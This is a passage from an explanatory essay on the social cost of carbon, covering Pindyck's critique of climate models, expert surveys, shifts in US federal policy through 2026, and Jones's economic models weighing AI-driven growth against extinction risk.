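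Pindyck lists several other problems. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, and some may have exaggerated to influence policy. Respondents who did not realize that "no additional steps" included existing climate policies would have overstated future damage. All of these would raise the estimated SCC. Some respondents may have ignored damage that GDP does not normally include, such as the loss of ecosystems, although the instructions told them to count it. That would lower the estimate, as would random errors in the discount rates they gave. Others may have been confused by questions about the growth rate of emissions, since governments usually set targets for the level. Pindyck could not tell whether the errors raised or lowered the estimate overall. Because he had promised confidentiality, he could not ask anyone to explain an answer or compare the people who replied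 with those who did not.

### A panel instead of the models

Metcalf and Stock thought a government needs a number it can defend, and they considered whether experts could supply it. They imagined the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, appointing a standing panel to agree on an SCC and reconsider it every five years. Such a panel could draw on the best science, report its uncertainty and tell researchers what to study next. But Metcalf and Stock doubted that outsiders could reproduce its reasoning. They also expected political pressure, because officials usually choose panel members to represent a range of views as well as for their scientific standing.

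They objected most strongly to what seemed to them to be a ban on using IAMs in Pindyck's proposal. A ban would exclude people who had spent their careers on these models, and a court might find it arbitrary to forbid a whole class of scientific tools.

In the 2015 article, Pindyck expects some experts to base their opinions on one or more IAMs, and comments, "That's fine". In the 2018 paper, he likewise lets respondents form their views however they like. Metcalf and Stock's objection would be a good one against a ban on relying on IAMs, but Pindyck had not proposed one.

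Letting experts use IAMs creates a different problem. If respondents take their probabilities from DICE or a similar model, the survey reintroduces the damage functions that Pindyck rejected and makes them harder to inspect. Anyone can change a coefficient in DICE and rerun the model, but readers of the survey cannot find out why one respondent expected a 2 percent loss and another expected 30 percent.

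Political appointments are less of a worry with a survey of several hundred authors than with a small panel, since Pindyck selected people by how often other researchers cited them. But someone still has to decide whose answers count. Keeping only the more confident respondents and trimming outliers more strictly lowered the estimates from $209–$295 to $67–$86. An official who wanted a particular price could choose the sample to get it, much as a modeler can choose the discount rate.

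Metcalf and Stock also thought it a mistake to concentrate on catastrophes, because ordinary damage is likely, matters greatly to poor countries and is easier to measure. Pindyck's own example supports them. He considers a stricter program, in which emissions fall by 5 percent a year and climate change does no damage at all, and gets an average SCC of $124 a ton. If the expert sees no chance of losing more than 10 percent of GDP, the average is still $55. The possibility of catastrophe accounts for more than half of the SCC, as Pindyck emphasizes. But he also says that the most likely outcomes cannot matter much unless the discount rate is around 1 percent, and here moderate losses alone justify $55 a ton at a discount rate of 4 percent.

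### Putting experts' answers into a model

Howard and Sylvan (2016), of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, agreed with Pindyck that IAMs relied too heavily on the opinions of their few developers. But in *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd*, they used a survey to correct DICE instead of replacing it. They argued that without a model, an economist would have to work out how a ton of CO2 affects temperature, damage and welfare, including all the feedbacks. They therefore thought experts should supply only the most uncertain inputs, such as damage and the discount rate.

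One survey went to 1,103 people who had published on climate change in leading economics journals, and 365 completed it. On average, they expected that warming of 3 °C by 2090 would reduce GDP by 10.2 percent, and the median estimate was 5.5 percent. When Nordhaus put almost the same question to 19 experts for a survey published in 1994, the average was 3.6 percent and the median 1.9 percent.

Howard and Sylvan also asked for the probability of losing at least 25 percent of world income indefinitely. The average answer was 22 percent, close to the 26 percent that Pindyck's respondents implied for a slightly smaller loss at an earlier date. But the median was only 10 percent, because a minority with very high answers pulled up the average. A government that relied on the average would prepare for a much larger risk than one that relied on the median, and a survey cannot show which is closer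 to the truth.

DICE's SCC for a ton emitted in 2015 rose from $23 to $113 when its damage function used the respondents' average estimate of the loss at 3 °C. Allowing for catastrophic losses raised it to $197 in one version. Using the respondents' lower discount rates as well as their estimates of ordinary damage raised the original $23 about tenfold.

This approach keeps the parts of an IAM that rest on physics, but Pindyck's objection to extrapolation still applies. Howard and Sylvan had survey answers only for 3 °C. They kept the quadratic damage function, which extrapolates a loss of 10.2 percent at 3 °C to 41 percent at 6 °C. When they tried fat-tailed distributions of damage, severe losses became so likely that DICE gave unreliable results or had no solution without extra constraints.

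They also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. Someone who gives 30 percent as the most likely loss cannot reasonably put the chance of losing more than 25 percent at only one in ten. For the estimates based on individual answers, they dropped about a quarter of the responses for contradictions like this, even though all the respondents had published research on the subject.

In 2022, Moore and colleagues carried out a more direct check by surveying researchers who had published SCC estimates. They invited 176, and 48 answered in full. Each gave a best estimate of the SCC and guessed the average in the published literature. The average guess was $60, less than half the $132 that Moore and colleagues had calculated. The respondents may have been thinking of the official US estimate, which was around $50, or may not have known the papers with very high results.

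Because of that error, the experts' best estimate of the SCC, $142, can be read in two ways. It is close to the true average, which suggests that the literature is about right. But 83 percent of the experts thought the literature too low, and their best estimate was 2.4 times what they believed the average to be. If that ratio reflects their view better than the dollar figure does, their estimate should be 2.4 times the true average, or more than $300. Moore and colleagues favor this second reading, which fits the $283 they obtained by reweighting published estimates.

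### Testing the experts

Pindyck did not consider his survey a substitute for expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. He recommended the kind advocated by Granger Morgan, a former IAM builder. An appendix to the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) describes the usual steps. Analysts choose perhaps 5 to 15 experts and give them the relevant research. The experts meet to agree on definitions and practice giving probabilities. An interviewer then questions each expert, often for several hours, asking about the same quantity in different ways and pointing out inconsistencies.

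The procedure is meant to reduce well-known biases. Many experts are overconfident, so the truth falls outside their stated ranges too often. One cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number and adjust it too little. An interviewer can counter this by asking for the highest and lowest estimates before the central one, or by asking what would have to happen for the truth to be worse than the expert's worst case.

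Pindyck asked his questions in the opposite order, starting with the most likely loss and then the probabilities of larger losses. He also asked how fast emissions would grow without new policies, and told respondents that growth might slow to about 2 percent a year. Their average answer was 2.3 percent. He reports that they largely agreed about emissions, but his hint may have produced some of that agreement.

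A long interview might have caught such problems, but researchers have little evidence that elaborate methods give better probabilities than simple ones. The National Academies note that few studies have elicited the same quantity in different ways. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, a review of elicitation in medicine, found a lack of empirical support for almost every choice of method.

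Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a way to test experts. Each expert answers several "seed" questions from the same field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90 percent of the time. With 11 questions, about one true answer should fall outside the expert's range. If five or more do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would miss that many only about 0.3 percent of the time. Cooke gives more weight to experts whose ranges are both accurate and narrow, and no weight to those who fall below a chosen standard of accuracy.

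In *The Social Cost of Carbon*, Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) applied this method to two inputs of the SCC, economic growth and future emissions. They recruited ten experts for each and asked 11 seed questions. Six of the nine growth experts who answered them met the usual statistical standard for accuracy, as did five of the ten emissions experts. Both panels did better than the 530 experts in 49 earlier studies, 75 percent of whom failed to meet the standard.

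Weighting the growth experts by their scores gave a noticeably more precise forecast than a simple average, and both were acceptably accurate. The gain was smaller for emissions. Fewer experts had passed in most earlier studies, and the weights had made more difference. Howard and Sylvan wanted future surveys of climate damage to include seed questions because people who are considered well informed, by their colleagues or by themselves, do not necessarily give more accurate answers. If they are right, Pindyck had little reason to trust his more confident respondents more than the others.

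Morgan remained skeptical of weighting experts by performance. He preferred to repeat the whole analysis with each expert's judgments and see whether the conclusion changed, rather than combine the experts. Pindyck's individual estimates come close to this, and the conclusion does change, with prices ranging from near zero to above $1,000.

Neither approach solves the problem for catastrophes. Seed questions help only if skill at answering them carries over to questions about catastrophe, and a good record on economic growth in past decades may be weak evidence that someone can foresee a collapse. Surveys about human extinction from AI face the same obstacle. The National Academies caution that elicitation summarizes what people know and adds no new information, and that people may know too little about some quantities to make an informed judgment.

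They also advise asking only about quantities that someone could measure, at least in principle. The loss of GDP that Pindyck asked about barely meets that standard, because it includes social unrest and damaged ecosystems, which have no agreed prices. Even in 2066, analysts will have trouble scoring his respondents' answers, which compare that year's GDP with what it would have been without climate change.

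## Is a poor model better than none?

If neither models nor experts can supply a reliable social cost of carbon (SCC), a government can still choose between an unreliable figure and none. Defenders of IAMs think the unreliable figure is clearly better. Pindyck doubts this, mainly because he thinks the people who publish such figures are not honest enough about them.

### The argument from honesty

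Pindyck allows that a very imperfect model might be better than none if everyone were open about its limits, but he thinks they often aren't. An IAM's many equations are hard to judge one at a time and harder to judge as a system. Someone enters assumptions about emissions and discount rates, and the computer returns temperatures and damages. The result has what Pindyck calls a "veneer of scientific legitimacy", although the equations express the modeler's opinion. A modeler who wants a particular SCC can nearly always get it.

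Pindyck's harshest comparison is with technical analysis, in which stock-market analysts look for "resistance levels" and "breakouts" in a chart of past prices. Many studies have found the method worthless, but its vocabulary impresses investors. He doesn't put IAMs on that level, but he says environmental economists should be ashamed to claim that IAMs can determine the SCC, just as financial economists would be ashamed to sell technical analysis. He adds that atmospheric scientists understand a great deal about weather but don't claim to know when the next hurricane will arrive.

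This argument claims that the models' outputs are unreliable, that they mislead the people who use them, and that governments should not base policy on the models. The evidence on damage at high temperatures largely supports the first claim.

The evidence on whether the models' outputs mislead people is mixed. The Interagency Working Group published four values for each year, explained how it had calculated them and called them provisional, so an official who read its report had fair warning. But when a 2014 bill in Congress proposed a carbon fee starting at $42 a ton, its sponsors' press release described the government's central estimate as "the value of the harms caused by carbon pollution", without giving the range. Still, Metcalf and Stock wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, the SCC had never decided the outcome of a major regulation. If so, any false confidence in it had done little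 damage by then.

Even if the models' outputs are unreliable and misleading, governments should stop using them only if two other things are true. One is that people would trust the number too much whatever range, warning or plain-language explanation came with it. The other is that governments would make better decisions with whatever they used instead. Pindyck defends the second claim by proposing his survey of experts as the replacement, but a government could accept his criticism, ignore his proposal and use nothing.

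### What happens when an agency leaves the number out

Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year, provides $70 million of benefits from cleaner air, and prevents a million tons of CO2 emissions. It passes a cost-benefit test only if the SCC is above $30 a ton. If an agency refuses to choose an SCC and counts only the other figures, it will reject the rule, just as it would with an SCC of zero. Metcalf and Stock therefore call it "indefensible" to wait for better research before using a figure.

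The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had defended its 2006 omission by saying the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases were "too uncertain to support their explicit valuation". The Ninth Circuit appeals court rejected this reasoning in 2008. It agreed that published estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed an SCC of $7 a ton, the average of $14, which it took from published estimates of worldwide harm, and zero, which it took as the harm to the United States alone. The later official figures came from the same kind of research, but the agency's method was much cruder.

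A federal district court in Colorado reached a similar decision in 2014. The Bureau of Land Management had granted a lease that let Arch Coal expand its mining in the Gunnison National Forest. The bureau quantified the lease's costs and benefits but left out the harm from greenhouse gases, saying that no standard method existed for measuring it. The judge replied that "a tool is and was available", meaning the Working Group's SCC, and ruled that the bureau had acted arbitrarily in treating the cost as zero.

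Both courts rejected uncertainty as a reason to value the harm from carbon emissions at zero, but neither decision shows that IAMs are accurate. The Ninth Circuit did not prescribe a method, as Dowlatabadi, Morgan and their coauthors note in Issues in Science and Technology, and the Colorado judge relied on the fact that an official method existed. Pindyck could reasonably cite the Colorado case as an example of the veneer of scientific legitimacy he objects to.

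The 1993 executive order on cost-benefit analysis also allows for benefits that are hard to quantify. In such cases it calls for a "reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. In the example above, an agency could report that the rule is worthwhile if a ton of CO2 does more than $30 of harm, and then explain why it believes the harm is greater. This takes less knowledge than choosing an exact SCC. It works well when the threshold is far outside the range that experts dispute, such as $2 or $2,000, and badly when it falls in the middle of that range. Dowlatabadi, Morgan and their coauthors doubted that the approach would succeed in practice, because agencies and courts had been reluctant to do without dollar figures even for civil rights laws.

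Some economists have made a subtler case for holding back. William Brainard showed in 1967 that a central bank unsure of the effects of its policy should sometimes act more cautiously. Metcalf and Stock reply that this result depends on the model. Marc Giannoni later found that the best way to guard against especially bad possibilities is to respond more strongly. Either way, uncertainty may change how strongly a government should act, but it gives no reason to bias the estimate of harm toward zero.

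### Five criteria for an official figure

Metcalf and Stock do not claim that the official SCC is accurate. They ask which method of producing one would best meet five criteria:

1. It uses the best available science and puts numbers on the uncertainty.
2. Other people can reproduce the calculation, and nonexperts can broadly understand it.
3. Outside experts review it, and the government updates it regularly.
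4. It shows researchers which questions to study next.
5. Courts are unlikely to find it arbitrary, and politicians have as little influence on it as possible.

They apply these criteria to several alternatives besides an expert panel. Letting each agency choose its own SCC would satisfy the courts but would waste effort and confuse the public. The government could instead average the carbon prices already used in places such as Sweden, British Columbia and California. That would be easy to explain, but it would make sense only if the politicians who set those prices had understood the science and ignored the industries that had to pay. A model built and run by the government would do better on several criteria. But its staff would have to make countless modeling choices, and people would suspect that political pressure had shaped many of them, especially since Congress and the president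 control the budget.

Metcalf and Stock preferred the Working Group's process. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in 2014 that it met federal standards for internal control. But they still saw weaknesses. The group had no fixed schedule for updates and no formal outside review, and it worked under the Executive Office of the President, so people would suspect political influence even if there was none. Metcalf and Stock endorsed a proposal by Pizer and colleagues for revisions about every five years, with regular reviews by the National Academy of Sciences and a written mandate from the White House budget office. On this view, each SCC figure is the latest estimate from a process of continuing revision.

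That is a good reply to the objection that the current figure is provisional, but it is less convincing as a reply to Pindyck. Most of the criteria concern procedure, and the one about science requires only the best available, so a method could meet all five and still be badly wrong about extreme warming. Revision also corrects mistakes only if new data reveal them, and nobody can learn the cost of a climate catastrophe from experience in time to prevent it. Metcalf and Stock themselves expect the uncertainty to remain after governments have had to make the main decisions.

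### Learning which inputs matter

Modelers can also defend IAMs without defending their dollar figures. Running a model shows which assumptions change the answer, and so where research would help most. Metcalf and Stock credit the Working Group with drawing attention to the discount rate, climate sensitivity and the damage function. They also think the public importance of the SCC helped prompt economists to re-examine damage functions. This supports publishing an official number as well as running models in universities, because an equation attracts more critics when it affects federal rules.

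Pindyck mostly agrees. He praised the early models as teaching devices, and he recommends Nordhaus's 2013 book *The Climate Casino*, which uses DICE, as an introduction for students.

But analysts can't use a model to learn how much a factor matters unless its developers included it. Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues (2022), in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*, point out that most standard IAMs fix the growth rate of GDP in advance. An analyst could vary every input in such a model thousands of times and never discover that damage to growth matters. Researchers discovered it only because they suspected the omission and rewrote DICE so that warming could slow growth, which substantially changed the recommended policy.

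### Prices that start from a target

Stern and colleagues propose setting a carbon price without estimating damage. They start with a goal that governments have adopted, such as net-zero emissions by 2050, and look for the cheapest way to reach it. The carbon price in each year is the cost of the most expensive emissions cut the plan requires that year.

An invented country with emissions of 5 billion tons a year shows how this works. It has four ways to cut them:

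| Measure | Tons it can avoid | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Better insulation | 1 billion | Saves $10 |
| Replacing coal plants | 2 billion | $30 |
| Electric vehicles | 1 billion | $80 |
| Cleaner steel and cement | 1 billion | $150 |

If the target is a cut of 3 billion tons, a price of $30 is enough, because insulation pays for itself and power companies will replace their coal plants at that price. A cut of 4 billion tons requires $80, and reaching zero emissions requires $150. The calculation doesn't use a damage function or depend on whether the government counts harm to foreigners.

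Real estimates of the carbon price needed to meet a climate target draw on engineering studies of when clean technologies become competitive, and on models of national and global energy systems. In 2017 a commission led by Stern and Stiglitz concluded that meeting the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would require a price of $50 to $100 a ton by 2030. Kaufman and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a path to net-zero US emissions by 2050 would require $77 to $124 a ton in 2030. By comparison, published estimates of the social cost of carbon range from below zero to more than $2,000 a ton.

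Target-based estimates agree better partly because they are easier to make. Analysts need to estimate the cost of mostly known technologies over about three decades, whereas an SCC requires estimating worldwide damage over centuries. But the comparison makes the target-based method look better than it is, because analysts fix the target before they calculate. The disagreement about how much protection is worth buying has moved from the damage function to the target. In the invented country, tightening the target from 3 to 5 billion tons raises the price fivefold.

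Stern and colleagues acknowledge a legal version of this problem. US agencies have to compare a rule's benefits with its costs, but a target-based price measures only the cost of cutting emissions. If an agency counts $80 as the benefit of avoiding a ton, every measure that costs less than $80 a ton will pass. Passing shows that the measure is a cheap way to reach the target, but not that the target is worth reaching.

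Stern and colleagues answer that governments must have weighed benefits against costs, at least implicitly, when they chose the target, and that they knew what the IAMs implied. This requires trusting politicians' judgment, which Metcalf and Stock refused to do for existing carbon prices. Stern and colleagues also say that a corrected SCC ought to match the target-based price at the level of warming where the cost of further cuts roughly equals the remaining harm. Someone has to judge the harm to know whether 2 °C is that level.

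The judgment can be much rougher, however. A government has to decide that warming beyond 2 °C is too dangerous, but it doesn't have to price each fraction of a degree. This is close to Pindyck's comparison of climate policy with insurance. Dowlatabadi, Morgan and their coauthors favor a cap on emissions or warming. They call the choice of a cap "inherently normative" and would give it to a national commission that included scientists, economists, ethical leaders and other citizens.

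Stern and colleagues suggest a compromise for cases where the law rules out a target-based price. The government would keep the IAM but restrict it to paths on which greenhouse gas concentrations never exceed the level consistent with the target. They concede that this leaves the model's other flaws in place.

### The US figure from 2017 to 2026

In early 2017 a committee of the National Academies recommended a redesign of the federal SCC. It kept the Working Group's basic approach but proposed replacing the three existing IAMs with a single framework made of separate modules. Specialists could then inspect and update the climate science, for example, without rebuilding the rest. The modular design addressed the complaint about black boxes, but it could not supply the missing evidence on extreme warming. Dowlatabadi, Morgan and their coauthors thought the committee had placed remarkable confidence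 in further modeling and that scarce research money should go elsewhere.

President Trump disbanded the Working Group that March and withdrew its reports. His administration kept using an SCC but counted only harm inside the United States. For a ton emitted in 2030, the central figure fell from about $60 to $8, both in 2018 dollars. Officials used the new figure when they replaced the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on CO2 from power plants. President Biden revived the Working Group in January 2021, which restored the worldwide figures the next month while working on new ones. In 2023 the EPA published its own estimate of $190 a ton, using the modular design that the National Academies had recommended.

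| Period | Central federal figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $60 for a ton emitted in 2030 (2018 dollars) | Worldwide harm, three IAMs |
| 2017–2020 | $8 for a ton emitted in 2030 (2018 dollars) | Harm inside the United States only |
| 2021 | $62 for a ton emitted in 2030 (2021 dollars) | Worldwide harm again |
| 2023 | $190 for a ton emitted in 2020 (2020 dollars), EPA | New modules, 2 percent discount rate |
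| From 2025 | None | Agencies told not to put a dollar value on emissions |

The largest proportional change before 2025 came from a decision about whose losses to count, not a discovery about the climate. This history supports Pindyck's complaint that officials can choose the inputs to suit their policy. It also shows an advantage of publishing the calculation, since anyone could see exactly how the administration got from $60 to $8.

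On January 20, 2025, Trump disbanded the Working Group again. His executive order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), criticized the SCC for "logical deficiencies, a poor basis in empirical science, politicization", and having no basis in legislation. It directed the EPA to consider removing the SCC from all federal decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that some members of Congress doubt that the method followed federal guidance, while others worry that outdated estimates understated the benefits of cutting emissions.

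That May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, sent agencies *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). He told them to consider greenhouse gases only as far as a statute plainly requires, and expected them to have to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. He added that even an agency that has to count tons of emissions because of a court ruling should not convert them into dollars, since the uncertainties are "too great" and the figures would "mislead the American public". Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* that the guidance revoked the $190 figure.

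Clark's reasoning closely resembles what the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2008. He noted that he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to put a dollar value on emissions. He told agencies facing a contrary appeals-court ruling to consult the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", the practice of declining to follow such a ruling in other cases. Michael Greenstone, an economist at the University of Chicago, responded that "feelings, not facts" would now guide federal policy, according to a news report by Lisa Friedman.

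The government has since gone beyond the SCC and begun repealing the rules themselves. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which had provided a legal basis for limiting them. Steven Jones's *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (2026) reports that Massachusetts, California and others challenged this in court in March, and that the case was still pending on November 19. In September the EPA (2026) repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed to rescind all the others.

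The agency advertised savings of more than $300 billion from the power-plant repeal. Under Clark's guidance, it puts no dollar value on the extra emissions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, has sued. In *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, three of its staff, Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), accuse the agency of hiding "a $2.2 trillion rabbit inside a $160 billion hat". Their group is a party to the dispute, but the agency does count the savings in dollars and the climate harm in tons, if at all, which is the kind of lopsided comparison that Metcalf and Stock had warned about.

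Some American policy still refers to the SCC. Pope (2026) reported in October, in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*, that the Virginia governor's new energy plan mentions it.

### Opponents of regulation and Pindyck's critique

Opponents of carbon regulation took up Pindyck's critique early. The Institute for Energy Research, a US group critical of carbon taxes, discussed his 2013 article when it came out and later quoted the 2015 paper at length. The institute presented him as credible because he supports government action on climate change. But it concluded that the case for aggressive intervention "keeps getting weaker and weaker", which Pindyck had not argued.

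The institute had called the models useless, yet it reached that conclusion partly by using standard models and IPCC estimates to argue that a 2 °C limit fails a cost-benefit test. That is a fair challenge to people who trust the models, but someone who has rejected them can't use it as proof. The institute also disputed Pindyck's claim that no data exist on warming and GDP, because the world has grown both warmer and far richer since 1750. But industrial growth caused much of that warming, so temperature and GDP would have risen together even if the warming did harm.

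The official texts show no sign that Pindyck's work influenced the 2025 decision. Neither Clark's memo nor the section of Trump's order on the SCC cites him. Some of the arguments overlap with his, including the worry about misleading the public and the doubts about discount rates, but Clark also lists as an uncertainty whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, which Pindyck does not question. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin also gave a plainly political reason in a news release, saying that the previous administration had used the SCC to "advance their climate agenda" at great cost. Trump had already withdrawn the Working Group's estimates in 2017, and might well have done so again even if Pindyck had never written about IAMs.

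None of this counts against Pindyck's description of the models, because who quotes him doesn't affect whether a damage function has evidence behind it at 5 °C. But the merit of his advice to stop using the models for policy depends on what governments do next. Pindyck wrote in 2015 that giving up on IAMs did not mean "we have to throw up our hands", and his own survey suggested a carbon price of $80 to $200. Dowlatabadi, Morgan and their coauthors shared his low opinion of the official numbers, but they warned in 2017 that simply abandoning dollar values could contribute to "retrograde policy developments" in the political climate of the time.

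Britain also stopped using the SCC to justify its climate policies, after the Stern Review and after it adopted binding emissions targets. It replaced the estimate with a legal limit on emissions. The US government, by contrast, has withdrawn its estimate while also repealing its emissions limits.

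## How economists model AI growth against extinction

Climate economists debated formal models long before governments used them. In 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained that people who warned of human extinction from AI had no such models, and called on them to build some. Several economists have since written models that weigh growth from AI against the risk of extinction, and the simplest can be solved by hand.

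Economic models that weigh AI growth against extinction look little like DICE. GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, is closer in form, and Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model. It links investment in computing power to the automation of work and to economic growth. But it doesn't include a chance of extinction, so economists can't use it to work out how much risk the growth would justify.

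### Jones's simple model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asked how long a society should use a dangerous AI that also makes it rich. In the simplest version of his model, AI raises the growth rate of consumption to g, but each year of use brings a probability h that AI kills everyone, called the extinction hazard. If society runs the AI for τ years, consumption per person rises from 1 to e^(gτ), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hτ).

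Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. So τ measures how far society pushes the technology rather than elapsed time. People in the model don't wait decades to get rich, and they can't stop halfway after seeing early results.

Jones also has to decide how bad extinction is. He sets the utility of being dead at zero and measures the value of a year of life, v, in years of average consumption. US agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. That comes to $250,000 for each of the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left. Jones puts consumption per person at about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

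With logarithmic utility, where η is 1, a person's utility is v today and v + gτ after τ years of AI. Expected welfare is then proportional to

W = e^(−hτ) × (v + gτ)

The size of the population and the rate of time preference multiply the whole expression, so they don't affect the best choice of τ. One more year of AI adds g to the utility of everyone who survives, but it also brings a probability h of losing everything. Society should stop when the gain and the expected loss are equal:

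g = h × (v + gτ)

which gives

τ = 1/h − v/g

Jones sets h at 1 percent and g at 10 percent, about five times the US growth rate over the past 150 years. The best τ is then 100 − 60, or 40 years. Consumption rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the probability of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. Jones's table gives the same figures. By comparison, US GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

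A planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction only because logarithmic utility keeps rising, however rich people become. If η is 2, utility takes a different form:

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

The 7 keeps a year of life worth 6 at today's consumption, which is 1. Utility can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only one-sixth better than it is now. The value of a year of life at any level of consumption is

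v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = 7c − 1

Society should stop when v(c), the value of a year of life, reaches g/h, which is 10. That happens after only 4.5 years of AI, when consumption c reaches 11/7, or about 1.57. The same rule applies with logarithmic utility, but the value of a year of life then rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold to raise that value from 6 to 10.

| Curvature of utility (η) | Rise in consumption | Years of AI (τ) | Probability of extinction |
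|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones calls the 1 percent hazard "completely made up", along with an alternative of 2 percent, at which society should not use the AI at all. He says the paper does not aim to give an exact answer. He offers a qualitative result about which assumptions matter, above all whether there is a limit to how good consumption can make a person's life.

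The model also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. Suppose everyone has the utility function above, with an η of 2, and would therefore stop running the AI once their own consumption reached 1.57 times today's average. Someone who consumes half the average would want to run the AI for 11.5 years and accept an 11 percent risk of extinction. Someone who consumes twice the average is already past the stopping point and would refuse any risk.

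### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model allows for the possibility that an AI capable of raising growth to 10 percent could also cure cancer and heart disease. Growth now takes place over time, and society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. Jones solves for the break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which adopting the AI is no better or worse than doing without it.

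If η is 2, welfare is proportional to

W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the rate of time preference, minus the birth rate, plus the death rate. Births and deaths matter because Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive, and a higher death rate leaves fewer people to enjoy the future.

Jones assumes that without AI, growth is 2 percent, the death rate is 1 percent and r is 2 percent. W is then 350 − 25, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, W rises to 341.7, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, r falls to 1.5 percent, W rises to 458 and the break-even risk rises to 29 percent.

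Jones repeats the calculation for a singularity, by which he means an AI that makes consumption infinite immediately.

| η | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2 or 3, growth has little effect on the break-even risk once AI can save lives. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 percent, the break-even risk at an η of 2 would be 26 percent. Extra consumption is worth less and less to people who already have plenty. Jones explains that longer lives, however, are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so a year of life gained is worth as much as a year lost to extinction.

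Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the break-even risk. Jones lowers r by 1.45 percentage points in the singularity case. With an η of 2 and no change in the death rate, the break-even risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because humanity has a more valuable future to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. Even without that effect, he finds that a planner who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50 percent if AI doubled the length of people's lives and the number of births each year stayed the same.

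In these results, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the risk of extinction much worse, which would lower the break-even risk. One reason to treat the two differently, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people can partly make up for ordinary deaths by having children, but not for extinction. Jones also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He suggests that his calculations apply once further delay would no longer reduce the risk.

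### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that AI will arrive. It begins by comparing the risk from AI to Covid-19. Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent from the disease and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by limiting their economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

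Jones doesn't put much weight on the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. An earlier model by Hall, Jones and Klenow implied that society would give up far more, 28 percent of a year's GDP, to avoid a disease that killed 0.44 percent of the population.

The value of life gives a similar result. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year. The calculation puts no value on future generations. But it gives the right amount to spend only if the money would remove the whole risk, so Jones adds an equation for what the money achieves:

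p(x) = p₀ × [(1 − φ) + φe^(−αx)]

Here p₀ is the probability of extinction with no spending, x is the amount spent, φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, p₀ is 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the probability of extinction to 0.75 percent. The risk arrives after ten years.

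With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. The share is high because the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of average consumption. Halving either the initial risk or the value of a life cuts the best share to 8.3 percent. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best share is 5.9 percent.

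Spending nothing can also be the best policy. This happens roughly when

ξ × T × M < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the risk arrives, and M is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3, and the first dollar spent on safety would cost more than it was worth.

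Because these inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 10 million draws. Every value within each range was equally likely.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
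| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

He also tried one variation in which people care about a future generation as large as the present population, and another in which the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent.

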